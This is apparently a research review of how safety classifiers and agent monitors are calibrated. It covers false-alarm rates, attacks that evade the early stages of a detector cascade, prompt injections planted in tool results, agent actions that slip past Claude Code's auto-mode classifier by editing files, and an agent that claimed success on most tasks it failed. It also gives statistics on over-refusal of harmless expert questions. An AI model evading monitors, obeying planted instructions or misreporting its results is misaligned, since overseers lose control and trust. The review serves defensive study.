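Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured how much attackers can gain by getting past the early stages of an antivirus cascade. Their detector first compares a file with known malicious patterns and a list of safe programs. A fast classifier then examines the file without running it and estimates the probability p that it is malicious. The last stage runs the file in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds, and another classifier judges its behaviour.

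In the standard version, the fast classifier can block a file but can't clear one, so everything it doesn't block goes to the emulator. The alternatives clear a file if p is at most δ, block it if p is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise send it to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues combined twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, with three ways of training the classifiers. Including the standard version, this gave 37 systems, each with its final threshold set near a 1% false positive rate.

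On ordinary malware, early clearing looked worthwhile. The system that was fastest to train had the widest clearing range and still caught about 96% of malicious files. The standard version took at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the others.

The team then tested attackers with four levels of knowledge about the first two stages, altering 700 malicious programs to evade detection. The standard version was the most robust at almost every level. In the system with the widest clearing range, attackers could get past the entire detector by fooling the fast classifier alone.

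Training accounts for some of this weakness. Some systems trained their emulator stage only on files that the earlier stages had left undecided. In the most extreme case, the stage trained on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost no attacks. But one group of twelve systems used the same trained models as the standard version and was still less robust overall, which suggests that the change in cutoffs also contributed. Systems were most robust at middle values of δ, not the smallest, possibly because a very small δ also stops the fast classifier from blocking files it is fairly sure about and leaves them to the less accurate emulator stage.

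Secrecy made a large difference at the first stage. In the standard version, the known patterns stopped about 75% of attacks from people who didn't know them and about 25% from people who did. All these results probably understate what attackers could do, because Ponte and colleagues optimised the attacks against the early stages and then tried them on the full detector, which would have been too slow to optimise against directly.

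In Anthropic's final system, too, the probe clears most traffic early, and the second classifier never reads that roughly 94.5%. Bounty participants tested this route by attacking the whole system, and they couldn't copy the first stage and practise on it, as some of the malware attackers could. The malware results therefore don't show that Anthropic's probe is a weak point, but they do show that a filter can barely reduce detection on ordinary cases and still reduce it substantially under attack, which is also a concern for cascades that check agents' actions. Choosing the first threshold to catch past attacks, as Cunningham and colleagues did, is safer than choosing it from ordinary traffic, but it doesn't account for attackers who target the filter.

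### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

False alarm rates on ordinary traffic are also poor predictors of the rates for people whose work resembles an attack. Some benchmarks measure these false alarms directly. MOSSBench, for example, pairs images with harmless questions that often cause mistaken refusals. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare several guards, including Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and the paper's own detector, FlowGuard.

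FlowGuard compares the model's predictions for the first token of its answer when it is given only the text, only the image, and both. Harmless text and images usually lead to compatible predictions, and combining them makes the model more certain. Attacks tend to disturb this pattern, so FlowGuard learns it from 10,000 harmless examples and flags inputs that deviate too far from it.

The table shows the share of harmless questions that got a correct answer with each guard in place.

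| Harmless test | No guard | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image questions (VQAv2) | 79.4% | 78.9% | 77.1% |
| Poor-quality photographs (VizWiz) | 56.2% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| Questions that resemble attacks (MOSSBench) | 82.1% | 74.8% | 79.5% |

Adding Llama Guard 4 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary questions and by 7.3 points on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. If wrongful refusals caused the whole loss and were equally likely on questions the model would have answered correctly and incorrectly, the guard refused about 0.6% of the ordinary questions and 9% of the MOSSBench ones. FlowGuard did worse than Llama Guard 4 on ordinary questions but better on MOSSBench, so an operator could rank either guard first, depending on which harmless questions they used for calibration.

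Yeon and colleagues also swept FlowGuard's threshold across harmless and attack cases, and found an AUROC of 0.942. At the default threshold, its false positive rate was 2.4%, compared with 11.2% for a detector based on how surprising the text is and 14.5% for one based on the model's confidence. A rate of 2.4% would still be high for a popular chatbot, since it is 48 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. Attackers with full access to the model could shape their attacks so that FlowGuard scored them as more normal. This lowered AUROC to as little as 0.78, but disguising the attacks further stopped them from working.

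### Why a low average can hide a high rate

He et al. tested more cleanly how much the harmless traffic matters by keeping the attacks the same and changing only the harmless cases. They used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Their probe on Llama 3.1 scored 87.6% when the harmless cases were random WildChat messages on subjects other than chemistry, but 68.0% when they were harmless chemistry questions from the same collection.

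Another test used 448 harmless prompts written around 64 alarming biological terms, in forms such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and so did a full classifier trained for the task.

The 2025 chemical weapons classifier had the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same sensitivity, so part of the problem was the classifier's limited ability to process advanced chemistry. The 2026 paper gives no comparable figure for the final system, but it reports that the probe, tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

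A very low overall rate can coexist with a high rate for one group, because the overall rate is an average weighted by traffic:

overall rate = sum of (each group's share of traffic × that group's rate)

If chemists with advanced questions send 0.1% of all messages and the classifier flags 26% of theirs, they add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall flag rate. A group's flag rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of traffic. If the overall rate is 0.05%, the classifier could flag up to 5% of messages from a group that sends 1% of traffic, and up to 50% from a group that sends 0.1%. At a 5% rate, a biologist who sends twenty messages a day has a 64% chance of at least one refusal each day, if errors are independent. Security staff can have the same problem with classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because their routine questions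 about malware use an attacker's vocabulary.

Certifying a 1% false-alarm limit for biologists requires 299 independent harmless cases, all from biologists. Adding more ordinary chats to the calibration set doesn't help, even if the operator already has millions from everyone else.

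## Held-out tests of monitors for AI agents

Calibration cases are harder to collect for an AI agent than for a chatbot because an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and the whole task often counts as a single case. Most tests of agent monitors are therefore small. In several of them, a carefully chosen threshold stopped working when the tasks changed.

### What a monitor reads

Some monitors read text, such as the user's request, the emails and web pages the agent has opened, and its replies. Others track its actions, including which tools it calls and how often it repeats itself. Activation monitors read the model's internal activations, like the probes in jailbreak classifiers. As Gao points out, a perfect reader with the same model and everything it has read could work out whatever the activations contain. But a small probe may extract the information more easily than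 a small text classifier.

An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a monitor. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026, *CURA*) gave an agent 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71 of them and ended 64 of those by claiming success.

A researcher who chooses a threshold after seeing the test scores can place it just above the highest score of any harmless case. The test will then show no false alarms, even if the monitor would raise some on new tasks. In a held-out test, researchers prevent this by training the score on one part of the cases, fixing the threshold on another, and running the finished monitor once on the rest.

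### Four settings and how Gao grouped the cases

Gao tested monitors in four settings, of which two involve agents:

- **Models Under Pressure:** does a message describe a high-stakes situation?
- **LASR:** will the model Llama 3.2 refuse a request? The monitor has to predict this before the first word of the answer.
- **AgentDojo:** an agent has just read a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. Will it carry the instruction out?
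- **ST-WebAgentBench:** an agent is operating customer-management software through a browser. Will it fail the task?

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on the visible text, one based on activations and one that combined them.

The AgentDojo agent tried each case up to ten times, and sometimes it obeyed the attacker on one attempt but not on another. Gao counted alarms per case rather than per attempt. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any harmful attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had a harmless attempt, 38 had a harmful one and 31 had both. This grouping suits a system that may retry a task, but it gives the monitor up to ten chances per case to raise a false alarm.

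Gao set each threshold by ranking the harmless calibration cases by their highest score, then going as far down the list as possible while keeping 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was within the limit. AgentDojo had 100 cases, so the threshold was the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. LASR had 372 cases, so the thresholds for the same limits were the 12th-highest and 28th-highest scores.

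A threshold can fail because there are too few calibration cases to set it, because attacks score no higher than the most suspicious-looking harmless cases, or because new harmless cases differ from the calibration cases. Collecting more calibration data of the same kind fixes only the first of these problems.

### High AUROC, modest detection

The table shows what happened on the test cases.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
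|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| Models Under Pressure | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| LASR | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
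| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but still missed more than a third of the high-stakes messages at the 5% limit. Small differences in AUROC can also correspond to large differences in detection. In this setting, adding activations to the text monitor raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but increased detection from 38% to 64%.

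Some of the misses came from the small calibration set. With 69 harmless messages, the only threshold Gao could certify for a 5% false-alarm limit was the highest harmless score, which produced false alarms on just 0.7% of test messages. LASR had plenty of calibration cases, and a less cautious threshold there raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. Most of its remaining misses were therefore refusals that scored no higher than some ordinary requests. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but leaving them out barely changed the combined monitor's 71% detection rate.

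In AgentDojo, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% led to false alarms in 14 or 15 of 75 cases. Gao calculated that 14 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the test and calibration cases came from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, as they would in deployment. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised only two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14%.

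The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit, with no false alarms at either. Its thresholds were evidently too high, perhaps because a few harmless calibration cases had unusually high scores. The AUROC is also not directly comparable to the detection rate, because it covers individual attempts while the detection rate covers whole cases.

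Results depended heavily on how many attempts made up a case. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5% of 38 harmful cases when all ten attempts counted, and 36% of 14 when Gao used one attempt per case and recalibrated. But the single-attempt results were very unstable. At the 10% limit, the monitor caught between 5% and 94% of harmful cases, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

In ST-WebAgentBench, the test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless cases. Setting a threshold that limits false positives to even 10% requires 29. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, so Gao did not count its false positive rate of zero as a success.

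### When a lower AUROC is better

Suppose a test has 10 attacks and 100 harmless cases. One monitor ranks every attack above 90 of the harmless cases but below the other 10. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it can't catch any attack without raising at least 10 false alarms. Another monitor ranks eight attacks above every harmless case and two below all of them. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.80, but it can catch 80% of attacks with no false alarms.

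Gao found a milder case of this in LASR. Retraining the activation monitor to rank well only where false positive rates are below 10% lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, so the improvement may be partly luck. A separate version for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%. AUROC and useful detection can therefore move in opposite directions, but this kind of retraining isn't a reliable way to improve detection.

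### How far the results reach

Gao's samples are too small to give precise detection rates for agents. Given sampling error alone, a monitor that detected none of 38 cases could have a true detection rate of up to about 8%. Both agent tests used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and read activations from one of its layers. The AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack, the ST-WebAgentBench test covered one software product, and no attacker adapted to the monitors. The other two tests were retrospective, because earlier results on those benchmarks were already known. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so results from a small model may overstate how well these monitors would work on frontier models.

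None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of at least 80% detection at both limits. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a monitor that catches 64% of dangerous cases with few false alarms could still be worth running.

### One threshold for a whole sequence

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses a single threshold for every step of an answer or conversation, and calibrates it on whole sequences. In its simplest version, the operator chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

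(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

n is the number of safe calibration sequences, k is how many of them the threshold would flag at any step, and ε is the permitted false alarm rate. With 100 safe sequences and a 5% limit, k can be as high as 4, while Gao's rule allows only 1. The looser rule keeps the false alarm rate below 5% on average over many possible calibration sets, so an individual operator may exceed it. Gao's rule gives each operator 95% confidence of staying below the limit.

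In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, this method kept false alarms within the limit, but how much it detected depended on the score it used. With false alarms limited to about 30%, scores from a model trained to check each step of a solution caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the solving model's own confidence caught about half. The method can limit the miss rate instead, but this produces more false alarms and requires unsafe examples that resemble future ones.

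Skipping the calibration can cause too many false alarms even when scores look like probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that stops an agent when its estimated chance of success falls below the permitted false alarm rate. On one set of questions, with a very loose limit of 40%, the rule stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. Making the probabilities more accurate doesn't solve this, because even if exactly 40% of runs with a score of 0.4 succeed, far more than 40% of successful runs may fall below 0.4 at some point.

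Calibrating the threshold on the lowest score in each successful run cut false alarms to 12%, but the monitor then caught only 36% of failures. Sadhuka and colleagues did better by estimating how much more likely the whole history of scores was in a failing run than in a successful one. With a threshold calibrated for that ratio, they caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms. In later tests reported in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, the single threshold performed about as well as this more complicated method and raised alarms earlier.

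The CURA monitor built by Kumar and colleagues uses CUSUM to add up signs of trouble, such as unusual screens and phrases like "going in circles". With a 10% limit on false alarms, it flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. Its AUROC for completed runs was 0.828, but counting the words and symbols the agent had produced gave 0.802, because failing runs tend to be longer. CURA's advantage was clearer while the agent was still working. In a comparison at the same limit, it caught 41% of failures and the count caught 34%. These were ordinary failures, so the results don't show how well CURA would detect an attack.

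### Calibrated thresholds on new tasks

All these guarantees assume that new harmless runs resemble the calibration runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor under fairly favourable conditions, because every test task had also appeared in training. Thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates between about 7% and 13%. The monitor caught between 51% and nearly 100% of failures, but the highest detection rates could come with late warnings. On customer-service tasks, a version trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failures, with an average of 17% of the run remaining. A version trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with an average of 55% remaining.

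Rewording a task can be enough to make a detector's threshold unreliable. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a detector that measures how closely an agent's reply matches the emails it has retrieved. A close match may mean that an instruction planted in an email is spreading to the next agent, but it may also mean that the user asked for a quotation. Xiao chose a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, then tried it on 192 replies to new request templates, with the emails in a different format. It flagged 7.8% of the replies from one OpenAI model and 35.9% of those from another. The chosen threshold also caught only 1 of 19 replies that did spread a planted instruction, compared with 11 for the default threshold.

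The calibration set was effectively smaller than 192 replies, because they came from only 24 request templates. If each template counts as one case, the lowest false alarm limit that can be certified with 24 cases is about 12%. That could explain the 7.8%, but not the 35.9%.

An operator can keep adjusting the threshold as new runs come in. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests this with monitors for robots. In most simulations the false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, close to its target, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together. In one set of tasks, the monitor caught 94% of failures when it was updated only on successful runs but 29% when it was updated on every run, presumably because the high scores of failing runs pushed the threshold up. An operator who recalibrates on unreviewed agent sessions risks the same loss of sensitivity.

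### A monitor built from agent traces

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that needs much less computation and looks only at the order of an agent's actions. Their software turns recorded runs into a map with one state for each type of action, such as searching or editing, and follows each new run across it. Coding agents that are about to fail often cycle through the same actions, so the monitor raises an alarm when a run becomes too repetitive.

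Cho and colleagues tested several thresholds on runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. At the strictest threshold, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11% of failures. At the loosest, it caught 85% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. They suggest using the strict setting to reset an agent automatically and the loose one to alert a person.

The loose setting is much worse than it sounds, because 84.3% of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3%. The precision formula implies that the monitor flagged about 72% of the successful runs. The same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6% for an agent that failed only 5% of the time.

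The strict setting looks more promising, but the test contained only about 63 successful runs. Even with no false alarms in those runs, the false positive rate could be nearly 5%. At that rate, precision could be as low as 11% for the agent that fails 5% of the time.

The monitor also raised too many false alarms on other datasets. On retail customer-service tasks, only 31% of its alarms were correct, slightly worse than flagging runs at random. On a second set of coding tasks, it caught every failure, but only 16% of its alarms were correct, no better than flagging every run. It did better on airline customer service, where 76% of its alarms were correct and about 60% of runs failed. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor results to maps that were too coarse to separate failing runs from successful ones, and say that such tasks need their own rules.

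Whether repetition is associated with failure or success depends on the task. On web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped back an average of 9.9 times, compared with 6.4 for failed runs, possibly because the agents were exploring.

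## Measurements of an action classifier in daily use

Small held-out tests can't measure how often a monitor interrupts ordinary work. Anthropic has measured this for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, reporting on its own product. An outside team tested the same classifier on harder cases and found much higher error rates.

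### What the classifier reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows edits to files inside the user's project and tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

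For each of these actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. If a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to a website, the classifier never reads them, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent.

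Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. A classifier that also read the agent's messages and tool results did worse on real cases of overreach. One that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### Two stages

The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The table gives the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026.

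| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also made the system miss 39 more of the synthetic thefts and about five more of the real cases. The second stage cleared 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, along with 11% of the flagged overreach and 4% of the flagged thefts.

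Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common overreach is. If one in 1,000 checked actions is overreach, about 1% of blocks would be correct with the first stage alone, and about 17% with both stages. At that rate, the second stage would prevent roughly 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. Most operators would probably accept that if the action deleted a branch, but not if it deleted a production database.

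The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

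In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

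### Why a block doesn't end the session

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which makes a sensitive threshold much easier to tolerate than it would be if every alarm ended hours of work.

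In practice, false blocks cluster. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million runs of three harmless actions. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

Retrying also gives an overreaching agent more chances. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the classifier would probably repeat its earlier decision more often than this assumes. In unattended runs, auto mode originally ended the process when the number of blocks reached a limit. By November, it still refused the blocked actions but let the agent continue. The change keeps false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also removes a limit on how often an unattended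 agent can try.

### From actions to sessions

A false positive rate of 0.4% per action can still affect most long sessions. If a session contains 200 checked actions and errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false block = 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%

By contrast, Vorwerck reports that at one customer, Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a denial. That figure includes correct denials, so at most about 10% of sessions had a false one.

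Shorter sessions could explain the whole difference. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he works in bursts of about twenty minutes, and much of what an agent does in that time is reading and editing files, which the classifier doesn't check.

Clustering would also lower the share of sessions with a false block. A session of 200 checked actions has 0.8 false blocks on average. If false blocks came in groups of three, perhaps because the agent kept trying to reach a server that the classifier didn't recognise, only about 23% of these sessions would have any.

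Users can also prevent some false positives. Anthropic lists pushing code to one's own repositories among the most common, and advises companies to tell the classifier which repositories and services they trust. This makes the classifier more stable, but it then checks data sent to trusted destinations less closely.

The two figures are therefore compatible, though Gusto's doesn't confirm Anthropic's. Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a classifier that blocked one random action in every tenth session would produce the same percentage. Gusto would have to review a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

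### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. The agent works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a separate model reviews its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads tool outputs as well as messages and tool calls. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

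*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

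The reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, but only 0.07% of all actions. If denials were independent, a session of 200 reviewed actions would have an 86% chance of at least one denial, while a session of 200 actions of any kind would have a 13% chance. Gusto's 10% is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many actions reached the classifier.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach. This isn't clearly better than auto mode's 17%, because it falls within the interval around that figure and the test cases were different. The choice of cases also affected OpenAI's own results. The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the team included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed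 the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about the two reviewers, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode off, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and none were adapted to either reviewer.

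### Hardening against planted attacks

In 2026, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and added rules about handling data.

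Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks alone may have been slightly smaller. Starting from 12%, the changes found on the unseen set would give a miss rate of

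0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

Neither company published a false positive rate for the hardened classifier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) discusses the risk of overblocking when a monitor steps in before actual harm occurs, but gives no error rates. Without a false positive rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking more actions. Extra context could reduce both missed detections and false blocks, as it did when Cunningham and colleagues' jailbreak classifier began to read prompts and answers together, but new rules about data could easily have increased false blocks.

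The March figure of 0.4% can't substitute for a current one, because auto mode has changed too much since then. Its default classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Sonnet 5. The March version had more than twenty default rules for blocking, and Anthropic's November documentation lists more than forty kinds of blocked action. But some rules became looser. The defaults blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch in March and allowed it by November.

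### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged each one for review. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

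Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions for minor reasons if those sessions run longer. They might also flag fewer, and then the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the flagging rate for either mode.

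People also choose their mode according to the work. The Gusto engineer with the short sessions told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, whichever method of approval is safer. Randomly assigning the mode would avoid this problem. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers came closer to this, because the testers and the classifier judged the same planted commands.

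### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 on tasks with deliberately unclear limits. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. The user's goal was always clear, but the request might not say exactly which items the agent could touch. For example, the agent might have permission to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

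The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The table separates the actions that the classifier checked from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | Falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
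| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Nearly half the misses were file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. These edits had the same effect as commands the classifier would have checked, though the agent wasn't trying to evade it. In November, auto mode still allowed most edits within a project without a check.

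Of the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it could hardly distinguish the two. Agents sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the count of false blocks, but a different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The classifier needed information about who owned each job or file, and that was often in tool results it couldn't read. For example, if the user never named a job, the classifier couldn't determine whether the agent had looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic had accepted this limitation to protect the classifier from planted instructions.

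In ordinary work, most harmless actions look nothing like overreach, which keeps the false positive rate low. Ji and colleagues removed those easy cases by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests measure different workloads. It is not known how often real requests are this ambiguous, so an operator can't safely assume that either miss rate applies to its own deployment.

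The classifier was also stricter when the stakes looked higher. When tasks involved production systems instead of development ones, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions that may be authorised, instead of refusing them. The test used one agent model, simulated systems and one run per request, so these percentages are less likely to hold elsewhere than the gap in coverage for file edits.

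### When the command looks harmless

Even a clear request can lead to a command whose effects the classifier can't see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

They built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. A detector that reads only the request and command must give both tasks the same score. Its sensitivity on these pairs therefore equals its false positive rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. Wu and colleagues found that such detectors blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins.

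The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A language model then reads this record and decides whether to keep the changes or undo them. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden harm and blocked 1.0% of their safe twins. Six existing systems let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1% of the harmful tasks. One of the six was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the range doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

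Running a command before deciding whether to allow it works only if the system can undo its effects. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall data that has left the computer, so it disables outside network access during the trial and gives the model that makes the decision a report of any attempted connections.

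## Case reports of safeguards that flagged ordinary users

User complaints can reveal false alarms that no test set contained. Many users complained of false alarms after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking and biology skills too dangerous for general use without new safeguards. It offered a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

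Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

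### "Hello" and "What is protein?"

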